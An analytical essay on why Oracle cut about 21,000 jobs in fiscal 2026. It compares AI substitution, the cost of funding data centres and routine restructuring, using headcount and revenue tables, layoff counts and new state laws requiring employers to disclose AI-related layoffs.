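If the funding explanation is right, AI led to job cuts through Oracle's customers' demand for computing power. OpenAI wants that power, and Oracle contracts to supply it. Construction uses the company's cash, so managers look for savings elsewhere and lay off, for example, someone who sells accounting software. AI hasn't taken over that person's work. Colleagues may take on the accounts, or Oracle may give smaller customers less attention and accept losing some of them.

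If Oracle had banned its staff from using AI but kept the OpenAI contract, it would still have the same leases and interest to pay, and so the same financial reason to cut jobs. With excellent AI tools and no data centres to build, it might still need fewer engineers, but it could shrink more slowly by not replacing people who resigned. Oracle actually had both the contract and the tools, and both grew during the same months, so the timing of the March layoffs can't separate the two causes.

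The reason for a job cut matters to the person who lost the job. Someone whose work an AI agent has taken over may need to learn a different kind of work. But if Oracle cut the job to free up money for interest payments, the person may have skills that Oracle would still want if it had the money, and learning to use AI tools might not have saved their job.

If Oracle cut jobs mainly to save cash, the pressure to keep posts empty should ease once free cash flow turns positive, which Oracle expects in the first half of 2028. It might then hire again in sales, support and older products. Continued cuts after that would count against the funding explanation, although Oracle may see no reason to replace staff it has managed without for two years, even when it can afford to.

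## The case that this was an ordinary restructuring

Oracle was laying people off years before it had capable AI coding tools or a shortage of cash. Those who see the fiscal 2026 cuts as an ordinary restructuring consider them an unusually large round of the layoffs Oracle makes regularly. They say the company was cutting back the medical-records business it had gained by buying Cerner, moving staff away from software that customers were leaving, and letting new managers reorganise the operations they had inherited.

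### The workforce before and after Cerner

The best evidence for an ordinary restructuring is Oracle's headcount record. Oracle had 132,000 full-time employees at the end of May 2021 (Oracle, 2021) and 143,000 a year later (Oracle, 2022). The second figure excludes Cerner's staff, because Oracle completed that purchase on 8 June 2022, eight days after its financial year ended (Oracle, 2022). Headcount was 164,000 by May 2023, according to Stock Analysis' company data page, *Oracle Corporation (ORCL)*. It was 159,000 in 2024 (Oracle, 2024) and 162,000 in 2025 (Oracle, 2025), before falling to 141,000 in 2026.

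| Full-time employees on 31 May, thousands | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 132 | 143 | 164 | 159 | 162 | 141 |
| United States | 45 | 48 | – | 58 | 58 | 49 |
| Other countries | 87 | 95 | – | 101 | 104 | 92 |
| Research and development | 40 | 44 | – | 47 | 50 | 43 |
| Sales and marketing | 35 | 38 | – | 32 | 31 | 25 |
| Services | 23 | 25 | – | 37 | 37 | 34 |
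| Cloud and software | 19 | 21 | – | 28 | 29 | 26 |

(The table omits hardware and administrative staff, whose numbers hardly changed. The 2023 figure has no breakdown.)

Oracle gained 21,000 people in the year it took over Cerner and lost 21,000 in fiscal 2026, which left it about 2,000 below its size before the purchase. The breakdown doesn't support the idea that Oracle simply undid the acquisition. Most of Cerner's staff probably went into services and into cloud and software, which together grew by 19,000 between 2022 and 2024 and have kept 14,000 of that increase. Oracle also still runs the health business, so the rest of the company must be smaller than it was in May 2022 by about 2,000 plus the number of people who now work in Oracle Health.

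Sales and marketing shrank most over the four years, from 38,000 to 25,000. The first 6,000 of those jobs had gone by May 2024, even though Cerner's salespeople had joined Oracle by then. AI can hardly explain those early cuts, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and tools that could carry out sales tasks on their own came later. The sales cuts of fiscal 2026 therefore look like a faster round of the cuts Oracle was already making.

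Oracle's research and development staff, by contrast, grew by 10,000 in four years, including 3,000 in fiscal 2025, and then shrank by 7,000 in a single year. If Oracle had long thought it had too many engineers, it probably would not have kept adding them until the summer of 2025. The Cerner purchase and the slow decline of old products are not recent enough to be obvious explanations for the reversal.

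Oracle's workforce has probably shrunk further since May. On 21 September 2026, *A culture of caring and connection*, a page on Oracle's website, listed the company's workforce as "130,000+". That is only a minimum, but a company with 141,000 employees would more naturally have written "140,000+".

### Oracle Health

Oracle paid about $28.3 billion for Cerner. It reported $5.9 billion in revenue from the business in fiscal 2023, which was about 12% of the company's total. In March 2023 Oracle said that Cerner's contracts had grown by about $5 billion since the purchase, but some hospital groups have since left for Epic Systems, the larger rival. Oracle's table of revenue by product has no line for the health business, so outsiders can't tell how much these departures cost the company.

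Oracle's layoffs began long before fiscal 2026. Telecare Aware, a health technology news site, described an earlier round that mostly hit internal jobs such as project management, process improvement, recruitment and marketing. In that round, Oracle laid off people with one or two decades at the company and withdrew job offers to new recruits. Cuts like these are common after a merger, because the combined company has two recruitment and two marketing departments and needs only one of each.

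Oracle Health was also among the units cut in fiscal 2026. Eurofound listed it in the September round, and the spring notice covered Kansas City, where Cerner had its headquarters. Its share of the 21,000 jobs is harder to establish, but The Next Web cites a TD Cowen estimate that Oracle let go 8,000 to 10,000 people at Oracle Health. If that is right, the unit alone could explain 38% to 48% of the net fall, and the reorganisation explanation would be much stronger.

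The estimate is difficult to check. The Next Web gives no link, date or method for it, and doesn't make clear whether the bank was forecasting cuts or counting them afterwards. Pennic (2026) reports in *Oracle May Cut 30k Jobs and Sell Cerner* that the bank's January forecast of job cuts covered the whole company. Quinn reports in *Oracle Eyes Mass Layoffs to Fund Data Centre Push* that the bank expected a saving of $8 billion to $10 billion. Someone may have misreported that saving as 8,000 to 10,000 people, but this is a guess, and the matching digits could be a coincidence.

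The published headcounts don't rule the estimate out, but they make it look high. Services and cloud and software, the two groups that grew most when Cerner joined, lost about 6,000 people between them in fiscal 2026. Even if every one of those jobs had been in Oracle Health, another 2,000 to 4,000 would have had to come from its engineers, salespeople and administrators. (This checks only the net loss, not the number of layoffs.)

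Cerner's original size provides a second check on the estimate that Oracle Health lost 8,000 to 10,000 jobs. Telecare Aware put Cerner at about 20,000 people, so a loss that large would be 40% to 50% of the original workforce, and a larger share of those who remained after the earlier layoffs. The site also repeated an estimate by The Register, a technology publication, that Oracle had laid off 10,000 people at Cerner in the earlier round. That number came from a single forum post. If both estimates were right, Oracle Health would have almost nobody left unless it had hired thousands of replacements, so at least one is probably wrong. A loss of several thousand jobs at Oracle Health in fiscal 2026 is plausible, but the published evidence is too weak to support a figure of 10,000.

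### Products that had stopped growing

Oracle's revenue grew by 17% in fiscal 2026, and cloud infrastructure supplied almost four-fifths of the increase.

| Revenue, $ million | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 10,234 | 18,101 | +77% |
| Cloud applications | 14,272 | 15,888 | +11% |
| Services | 5,233 | 5,743 | +10% |
| Hardware | 2,936 | 3,084 | +5% |
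| Software support | 19,523 | 19,804 | +1% |
| Software licences | 5,201 | 4,737 | −9% |

Oracle's old business, licences and support, needs salespeople to win each licence and support staff who know the many versions that customers still use. When customers move to the cloud, Oracle can update the software for everyone at once. Oracle believes this migration is in its early stages. Over the past three years, customers who gave up support contracts for the cloud added $5.4 billion to its annualised cloud revenue.

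So Oracle would have had a good commercial reason to move people and money from the old business to the new one even without any AI tools. The Next Web reported that teams working on cloud infrastructure and AI were largely spared and that some grew, which fits this explanation. The 2025 job cuts fit it less well, because they reportedly affected the infrastructure division too.

Weak demand can't explain the job cuts in services, where revenue grew by 10% while the workforce fell by 8%. The segment's profit margin rose from 19% to 27%. Only one of Oracle's six revenue lines shrank. That was licences, which fell by $464 million and make up just 7% of total revenue.

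Outsourcing explains a little of the drop in services staff. Oracle spent $54 million less on services employees than the year before and $37 million more on outside contractors. At $150,000 each, that $37 million would pay for about 250 people, but the services workforce fell by 3,000. Oracle may have had more consultants than it needed, or the ones who stayed may have worked harder. They may also have finished projects faster with AI, as Sicilia has claimed. Revenue growth with fewer people is what we would expect if AI replaced workers, but any successful efficiency drive would produce the same result.

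### New managers and the movement of jobs abroad

Safra Catz, who had been chief executive since 2014, handed over to Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia in September 2025. Magouyrk had been running Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, and Sicilia the division that sells software to particular industries. That month Mark Hura, who had run North American cloud infrastructure sales, took over worldwide sales. New managers often reorganise the departments they take over, and a sales chief from the infrastructure business might want fewer people selling licences. Sales and marketing lost a larger share of its staff than any other large group.

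The timing only partly supports this explanation. Oracle had already approved a $1.6 billion plan and carried out the August layoffs while Catz was still in charge. Magouyrk and Sicilia had become presidents in June, so they may have helped design the plan, but Oracle hasn't said so. The change of leadership is a better explanation for the $489 million that Oracle added in March, after the two men had been in charge for six months.

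The new finance chief, Hilary Maxson, had little to do with the cuts, because she started on 6 April 2026, six days after the emails went out. Oracle's announcement of her appointment (2026) thanked Doug Kehring for running the finance organisation for the previous six months, so he held the job when the company enlarged the plan. Magouyrk praised Maxson's "experience scaling capital intensive global organizations". That experience suits a company whose main problem is paying for data centres, so her appointment is slightly better evidence for the funding explanation than for an ordinary change of management.

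Moving work to cheaper countries is another ordinary reason for layoffs, but it appears to explain little of the fall in Oracle's headcount. Oracle tells investors that it manages expenses by hiring in countries where technical expertise costs less, and all of its net headcount growth in fiscal 2025 was abroad. But in fiscal 2026 the share of its staff in the United States fell only from about 36% to 35%. If the share had stayed the same, Oracle would have had roughly 1,500 more American employees in May 2026, equal to 7% of the net fall in headcount. Cuts at Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, could have produced the same change, because the American share was 34% before Oracle bought Cerner.

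These figures could hide larger movements. Oracle might have moved thousands of American jobs to India while cutting thousands of others there. The reports of heavy layoffs in India make a one-way transfer unlikely, and the United States is the only country for which Oracle publishes a headcount.

### The earlier restructuring plans

Oracle has recently adopted a new restructuring plan every two years. In its quarterly report for the period to August 2022, Oracle (2022) referred to the savings it expected from its fiscal 2022 plan, and plans for fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026 followed. At the end of every fiscal year from 2023 to 2025, the company owed about $200 million or more for restructurings it had already begun, so it was almost always dismissing people under one plan or another.

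Oracle recorded $432 million for the 2024 plan in its first year and $314 million in its second, a total of $746 million. It attributed the plan to acquisitions and "certain other operational activities". It also enlarged the plan partway through, just as it later enlarged the 2026 one. The costs were spread across the company in much the same way both times:

| Share of the plan's recorded cost | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
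|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | 41% | 37% |
| Services | 11% | 17% |
| Hardware | 3% | 4% |
| Outside the segments | 45% | 42% |

This similarity is some of the best evidence for the reorganisation explanation. If AI coding tools had been the main new cause in fiscal 2026, engineers' share of severance should have risen. Oracle records most of engineers' severance outside its segments, and the share recorded there fell slightly. But that row also includes administrative staff, so a fall in administrative costs could have hidden a shift towards engineers. The table doesn't count against the funding explanation, because a company that needs cash might well cut every department by a similar proportion.

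The plans differed much more in what happened to the total workforce. Oracle's headcount fell by only about 2,000 between May 2023 and May 2025, the two years of the 2024 plan. At $60,000 to $120,000 per layoff, the range of averages suggested by the 2026 plan, $746 million would have paid for about 6,000 to 12,000 layoffs. Oracle must therefore have replaced most of the people it dismissed, as well as people who resigned. In fiscal 2026, by contrast, it left most of the vacated jobs unfilled.

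### Why the bill was so much larger

Oracle's restructuring and other expenses in fiscal 2026 were almost five times the previous year's, but this exaggerates the change because fiscal 2025 was the second, cheaper year of the old plan and fiscal 2026 was the first year of the new one. First-year expenses were $1,804 million under the new plan, about four times the $432 million under the old one. The new plan is expected to cost $2,103 million in total, nearly three times the old plan's $746 million. Even on the fairest of these measures, the 2026 plan was far larger than Oracle's usual restructuring.

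The headcount record gives the same impression. Between 2017 and 2021 the workforce shrank by 1,000 to 3,000 people a year, according to Stock Analysis, and the largest fall between then and fiscal 2026 was 5,000, in fiscal 2024. The fiscal 2026 fall was more than four times that size, and The Next Web ranks it among the deepest in Oracle's history.

These comparisons allow a rough estimate of how much of the 2026 plan's cost was routine. Another plan of the usual size would have cost between 24% and 35% as much, depending on whether one compares first years or whole plans. Something else has to account for the remaining two-thirds or three-quarters. A hiring freeze can't explain it, because leaving posts empty lowers the headcount without adding to severance costs.

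Supporters of the reorganisation explanation can argue that Oracle's past plans are a poor guide because it had never shrunk a business like Cerner before. A large one-off cut at Oracle Health, together with a change of chief executive and the decline of licences, might make an ordinary restructuring three times its usual size. But Oracle had owned Cerner for three years before the plan began and had already cut jobs there under earlier plans. The argument also depends heavily on TD Cowen's figure of 8,000 to 10,000, and it does not explain most of the 7,000 jobs lost in research and development unless they were largely in Oracle Health.

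Supporters of the funding explanation accept that most of the ordinary reasons help explain where the cuts fell. But they argue that Oracle, which had put up with slow-growing software and a troubled health business for years, acted in the summer of 2025 because of the coming bill for data centres. That bill also led TD Cowen to suggest selling Cerner. On this view, Oracle Health and the licence business were the easiest places to save because their results were weak, but Oracle's need for cash determined how much it saved.

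Substitution by AI is a more plausible explanation for the cuts that ordinary reasons explain poorly. Oracle had been hiring engineers until shortly before it began dismissing them, and in March its executives attributed smaller engineering teams to AI. The services business also did more work with fewer people. But AI explains the March increase in the restructuring plan better than it explains the original plan of summer 2025, which Oracle already expected to cost more than twice as much as the 2024 plan.

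## How far a company's own account of AI layoffs can be trusted

Only Oracle knows why it chose the jobs it cut, and it has told investors that AI was part of the reason. That statement is weaker evidence than it would be if Oracle had no stake in the matter. Like other companies, Oracle has many reasons to credit AI for layoffs and many reasons to keep quiet about it.

### Why a company might name AI, or avoid naming it

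Investors usually prefer a company that is becoming more efficient to one that hired too many people or can't find customers. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the research firm Oxford Economics suspected some employers were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" for this reason. According to The Biggish, a technology site, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution also thinks investors like to hear that AI was responsible for layoffs.

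It is less clear that investors reward companies for attributing job cuts to AI. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes share prices as often rising when companies present cuts as part of an AI strategy. But *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a study in which shares fell at 56% of companies in the months after they announced a smaller workforce. That figure covers job cuts in general, so it doesn't show how investors react to a mention of AI. Managers who expect a reward have a motive to credit AI whether or not the reward comes.

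Companies that sell AI can also use their own layoffs as advertising. Oracle builds AI agents into its business software and rents chips to the companies that develop AI models, so its data centres will pay off only if customers keep buying AI. Oracle can sell both products more easily if it can show that it needs fewer engineers itself.

Oracle had less need than some companies to disguise weak demand, because its revenue grew by 17% in fiscal 2026. It had more reason to avoid discussing a shortage of cash or the hospitals that had left Oracle Health. Lenders were already nervous, and talk of smaller, faster engineering teams was much less likely to worry them.

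A company's reasons to stay silent about AI's part in layoffs mostly concern employees, politicians and legal risk. Employees have little reason to document their work for an AI system, or to help colleagues use one, if they expect to lose their jobs as a result. Politicians from both major US parties have proposed laws on AI layoffs. Lawyers may prefer vague wording because a specific claim about what AI did is easier to disprove.

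Oracle's statements follow this pattern closely. It named AI to investors in March and June. The quoted passages of its 31 March email to staff do not mention AI, and it described the layoffs to Washington state in equally general terms. CXM's *Oracle Cut 21,000 Jobs Last Year* also quotes a statement to CNBC in which Oracle said it would restructure its development group "as our cloud and AI businesses grow". That statement presents AI as something Oracle sells and does not suggest that AI was doing its employees' work. The email and the March announcement are therefore poor evidence of whether AI played a large part in the cuts or none.

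Oracle's June annual report deserves more trust than its March announcement, partly because of the legal rules and partly because a risk factor is a bad place to advertise. The report's sentence about AI appears in a passage warning that restructurings could lead to the loss of skilled staff and institutional knowledge and harm morale. The wish to please investors explains the March claim much better than the June one, but Oracle's lawyers had reason to include the June claim even if AI had affected only a few jobs.

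### The charge of AI washing

Critics call it AI washing when a company credits AI for job cuts that had other causes. According to Fortune (2026), the market research firm Forrester also applies the term to layoffs that companies make too early because they expect AI to deliver savings. But if Oracle's managers sincerely believed that AI would soon do the work, they were making a forecast that might turn out wrong, and "washing" is a misleading word for that.

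Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that technology executives use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a paper from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, also cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies with too many staff. Both men have a financial interest in AI and might want to protect it from blame for unemployment, so their views also deserve less weight.

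In 2025 American employers cited AI for more than 54,000 layoffs and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. Economists have pointed to this contrast as strange, since tariffs had raised many companies' costs. Companies may have avoided blaming tariffs because they were afraid to criticise the president's trade policy. In that case, even if they did not exaggerate the role of AI, they would still be choosing their stated reasons partly for convenience.

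The Biggish reports that 59% of surveyed firms admitted framing cuts as AI-driven for the sake of appearances. It also cites a Resume.org survey in which 44% of firms blamed AI for cuts they expected in 2026, while only 9% said AI had fully replaced workers. The gap between 44% and 9% is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks, because a team can shrink when AI does part of each person's job without fully replacing anyone. The 59% figure would be strong evidence if the firms were typical, but polls of this kind often serve as publicity for the companies that run them.

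Reversed layoffs are weaker evidence of dishonesty. In some studies, about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision, according to TechSpot. Those companies may have overestimated AI, but their managers probably believed it would work.

The national figures show no sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. SIEPR's economists found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Torsten Sløk, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, went further and said there was "zero evidence" of AI taking jobs. The figures are good evidence against a large effect on the whole economy, but they show almost nothing about whether companies are telling the truth. Employers attributed about 142,000 job cuts to AI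 in the first eleven months of 2026, less than 0.1% of an American labour force of roughly 170 million, so the unemployment rate would hardly have moved even if every one of those attributions were true.

The most persuasive reply to the charge of AI washing is that companies also hide AI's effects. A company that stops hiring, or doesn't replace people who resign, never has to announce or explain a layoff. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say they see AI's influence more in merged roles and avoided hiring. Goldman Sachs finds the weakest employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, where today's AI tools are most useful. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), Goldman strategist Sarah Dong describes the effect on the labour market as "increasingly visible in recent months". Much of the evidence for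 AI washing also dates from 2025 or early 2026, before the latest improvements in the tools.

This reply makes it plausible that public announcements understate AI's total effect, but it doesn't make any particular announcement more believable, since one company can exaggerate while others say nothing. Oracle could have done both, by overstating AI's part in the layoffs and not mentioning the posts it left empty.

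### What other large employers said

Amazon's explanation changed within months. In a June 2025 memo to staff, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted that AI would shrink the company's office workforce over the next few years. In October, Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs while increasing its investment in AI, NewsNation reported. By then it was attributing the cuts to a drive against bureaucracy, according to ITPro. Both explanations could be sincere, because Jassy's memo was a forecast. But anyone who had relied on the memo to count the 14,000 as AI layoffs would have had to reclassify them.

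Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was blunter. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites a CNBC headline from September 2025 in which he confirmed 4,000 layoffs in customer support "because I need less heads". Salesforce sells AI agents for customer support, so the claim also promoted its product. The company told CNBC that it had moved hundreds of the affected staff to other work and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. The 4,000 was therefore probably a reduction in posts, much like Oracle's 21,000, with fewer people laid off.

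Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, credited AI in a letter to shareholders when he cut its workforce from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) mentions the letter alongside Oracle's filing. Block cut about 40% of its staff, three times Oracle's percentage, and Dorsey stated his reason much more clearly than Oracle did.

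The software company Atlassian moved in the opposite direction to Amazon. ITPro reported that it denied AI had anything to do with an earlier round of cuts in customer service. By December 2026, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial report, listed it with Block and Snap among the companies that had announced large cuts because of AI that year. The two accounts concern different layoffs, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that citing AI as a reason for job cuts had become more acceptable by 2026.

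Journalists sometimes supply the explanation for layoffs themselves. When Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, CXM presented this as the same exchange of staff for data centres that Oracle had made. TechSpot listed Meta among companies whose layoffs resulted directly or indirectly from AI. Neither article quotes Meta on the reason, so they don't show how companies explain their own layoffs.

These claims differ in how far they can be checked. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, and the labour-data company Lightcast think a credible plan must name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Benioff named a department and a number. Oracle named its product development teams in March without giving a number, and its annual report, though a more serious document, named neither the teams nor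 a number.

The Next Web called Oracle's filing a rare case of a major technology company linking job cuts to AI in a securities disclosure, and CXM also called such disclosures rare. Neither article compares Oracle's report with other companies' filings, and there are earlier examples in documents for investors. In May 2025 the security company CrowdStrike filed a letter with the SEC in which its chief executive told staff, while cutting about 500 jobs, that AI was reducing the company's need to hire. Block also routinely submits its shareholder letters to the SEC.

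Oracle was therefore not the first company to connect AI and job cuts in a document filed with the regulator. A past-tense admission in a 10-K may still be unusual, since annual reports are usually more cautious than letters from chief executives. But the articles give no evidence that it is "rare", and the sentence would be no more precise if it were.

### Counting layoffs by the reasons companies give

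The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Every month the firm totals the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reasons the employers gave. It has tracked AI separately since 2023. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals to November 2026. The AI figures come from reports on the same data, including *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

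| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts credited to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's share of announced cuts quadrupled in a year, partly because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. The monthly figures are too erratic to measure what AI can do. They fell by 97% between May and October, while the tools kept improving, then rose more than sixteenfold in a month.

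A few large announcements probably cause most of these swings. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan may therefore account for much of November's AI total, although few of those people have lost their jobs yet.

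Oracle's cuts are hard to fit into a count of this kind because the company never announced how many people it was laying off. It named AI in its annual report, twelve weeks after most of the layoff emails went out. Anyone classifying the cuts would have had to guess the number and the reason in March, or revise them in June.

Challenger's category also mixes two of the explanations for Oracle's cuts. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying in April that AI was taking the money for these jobs whether or not it was taking over the work. On that reading, a company could cite AI truthfully after dismissing people to pay for data centres. The 142,393 figure therefore counts layoffs that employers connected with AI in some way, and the number of people whose work AI took over could be much lower.

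Since March 2025, the form companies use to notify New York State of large layoffs has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. A company that ticks it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box, according to an article in the National Law Review.

Automation very likely contributed to at least some of those layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is compulsory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A company gains nothing with investors by ticking it and may attract unwelcome attention from the state. New York's zero and Challenger's 142,393 are therefore both consistent with employers mentioning AI only where it helps them.

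### How many American layoffs AI causes

Goldman Sachs published the most recent estimate in the first week of December 2026. Its economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg points out that the count includes only announced cuts that companies attributed to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and posts that were never refilled.

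Goldman's number is close to Challenger's but doesn't independently confirm it, because both rely on what employers say. Challenger's total since 2023 was about 193,000 by the end of October (214,218 by the end of November, less that month's 20,992), about 15,000 fewer than Goldman's for the same period. The two organisations evidently classify some announcements differently.

Goldman also models AI's effect without relying on companies' explanations. As of June, it estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs AI added there. This estimate is more useful for judging AI's overall effect than for counting layoffs, since it can include people companies never hired. It also depends on Goldman's assumptions about how employment would have grown without AI.

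Employers attributed about 13,000 job cuts a month to AI in 2026, according to Challenger's figures. That is less than 1% of the more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals that the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted in a typical month in recent years. In Gallup polling published in June, a similar share of laid-off workers, 1%, named AI as the primary reason. Workers may not know why their employer chose them, and Gallup warned that AI can lead to wider reorganisations that companies describe in other terms.

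The website SkillSyncer reports a much larger share because it counts rounds of layoffs. Employers cited AI or automation in 56% of the 267 rounds it had recorded by 1 July 2026. It counts small and large rounds equally, and includes a round in full even if AI was only one of several reasons, so a single sentence about AI from Oracle would be enough for its cuts to count.

AI is also adding jobs outside the offices that adopt it. Goldman estimates that construction employment related to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. The 208,000 layoffs can't be subtracted from this estimate of extra employment, because they are a count of announcements. The construction jobs also end when the data centres are finished, and few laid-off software engineers could take them.

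Goldman expects more layoffs later. In October it estimated that AI could displace one in eleven workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions. Oracle cut jobs during a year of fast growth, which doesn't appear to fit that pattern. But a company that urgently needs cash faces some of the same pressure as it would in a recession, so the cost of data centres could have led Oracle to make AI-related cuts that it would otherwise have put off.

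### Laws that would make companies explain

Lawmakers in several states have tried to get better information than employers volunteer.

| Measure | Status | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force for layoff notices since 1 October 2026 | Whether the layoffs relate to their use of AI or other technological change |
| California SB 951 | Signed on 30 September 2026 | Jobs lost to AI or automation, the work it will do and the type of system |
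| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 | Yearly estimates of jobs lost, added or left unfilled because of AI |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill before Congress | Layoffs related to AI |

California's law requires the most detail about each layoff. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), it applies when an AI system or other automated technology causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer must then give the number, occupation and location of those jobs and describe the functions the technology will perform. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, but the enacted text contains no such date, and California laws without one normally take effect on 1 January.

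Oracle notified California of 702 layoffs on 1 April 2026. Under the new rules, it would have had to say which of those jobs AI was taking over, if AI was a substantial cause. It would not have had to report layoffs made to save money for data centres in this way, because AI would not have replaced those workers or automated their jobs. A truthful notice could therefore help show whether a company replaced workers with AI or cut them to fund data centres. But the employer still decides what counts as "substantial", and can avoid the question by calling AI a minor factor.

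The New York bill would cover hiring and working hours as well as layoffs. It would apply to businesses in the state with more than 50 employees and to every publicly traded company that operates there, with penalties of up to $500 a day for failing to report. Supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), and she has until the end of the year to decide.

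Critics doubt that companies could answer accurately. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that most AI tools make workers more productive without replacing anyone outright, so it is unclear when AI has contributed to a layoff. This objection is serious and applies equally to the sentence in Oracle's annual report. An estimate of the number of jobs would still be an improvement, because investors and former employees could compare it with Oracle's headcounts and other statements. If Hochul signs the bill, the first reports are due on 1 March 2027.

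## What hiring, payroll and output show after the cuts

Until disclosure laws produce better information, Oracle's actions since the cuts can help check its reasons for making them. If AI had taken over the work, Oracle should manage as well as before without refilling the posts, whereas it should have trouble keeping up if it cut staff only to save money. Oracle has published results for one full quarter (June to August 2026) since the fiscal year ended, and it began another round of layoffs two weeks after that quarter ended.

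### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Work after the cuts | Vacated posts | Pattern of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Output holds or grows | Stay empty | Deepest where AI tools are most useful |
| Funding | Oracle drops or delays work, or passes it to contractors | Stay empty while cash is short | Follow spending on data centres |
| Reorganisation | Output falls in weak units and grows in others | Oracle hires in other units | Stay within weak units |

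Until Oracle's free cash flow turns positive, unfilled jobs are a poor test of whether AI has replaced workers, because a shortage of cash would also keep those jobs unfilled.

Output could distinguish between the two explanations sooner, but Oracle publishes revenue, which can hold up long after service gets worse. Customers sign contracts for a year or more, and a company that runs its payroll on Oracle's software can't easily switch to another supplier.

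### Staff costs in fiscal 2026

Oracle ended fiscal 2026 with 13% fewer people, but its expenses for the year hardly reflected the drop. Sales and marketing expenses fell by $320 million, or about 4%, mainly because of lower staff costs, although the department lost 19% of its people. Staff costs in research and development rose by $234 million, even though that department lost 14% of its people.

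Timing explains much of this. Suppose an engineer who cost Oracle $180,000 a year left at the end of March without a notice period. Oracle saved two months' pay, or $30,000, but its year-end headcount fell by a whole person. If the same engineer had left at the beginning of November, Oracle would have saved $105,000. (Severance, a separate expense, doesn't affect the comparison.)

Averaging the headcounts at the start and end of each year roughly allows for this. By that average, sales and marketing had 11% fewer people in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. Research and development had only 4% fewer, partly because it was still growing in fiscal 2025.

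With 4% fewer people, staff costs in research and development should have fallen slightly if pay had stayed the same. Instead they rose by $234 million, of which about $167 million came from stock awards rather than cash pay. A company short of cash might prefer to pay engineers in shares, but so might one competing for AI specialists, which makes this only slight support for the funding explanation.

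The department's total expense per person, including equipment, rose from about $203,000 to $221,000. That could happen if Oracle replaced some of the people it dismissed with higher-paid ones, or if it mostly cut jobs in countries with lower pay.

In services, a $37 million increase in spending on outside contractors offset about two-thirds of the saving on staff. The funding explanation predicts this kind of shift. However, the increase is less than 1% of what the services business spends, and Oracle may have needed more contractors because that business was growing.

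### Revenue per employee

Oracle's revenue per employee, based on year-end headcount, rose 35% in one year, from about $354,000 in fiscal 2025 ($57.4 billion and 162,000 people) to $478,000 in fiscal 2026 ($67.4 billion and 141,000 people). This looks like strong evidence that AI let fewer people do more.

About half of the rise in revenue per employee comes from the smaller headcount. If Oracle had still employed 162,000 people, the figure would have risen by 17%. Using year-end headcounts also exaggerates the change, because people who left in the spring helped earn most of the year's revenue but aren't in the final count.

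Cloud infrastructure accounted for $7.9 billion of the $10.0 billion rise in revenue. That revenue would have grown just as fast if nobody at Oracle had used an AI tool, and a data centre with twice as many chips doesn't need twice as many staff.

| Revenue per full-time employee | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue, year-end headcount | $354,000 | $478,000 | +35% |
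| All revenue, average headcount | $358,000 | $445,000 | +24% |
| Without cloud infrastructure, year-end headcount | $291,000 | $349,000 | +20% |
| Without cloud infrastructure, average headcount | $294,000 | $325,000 | +11% |

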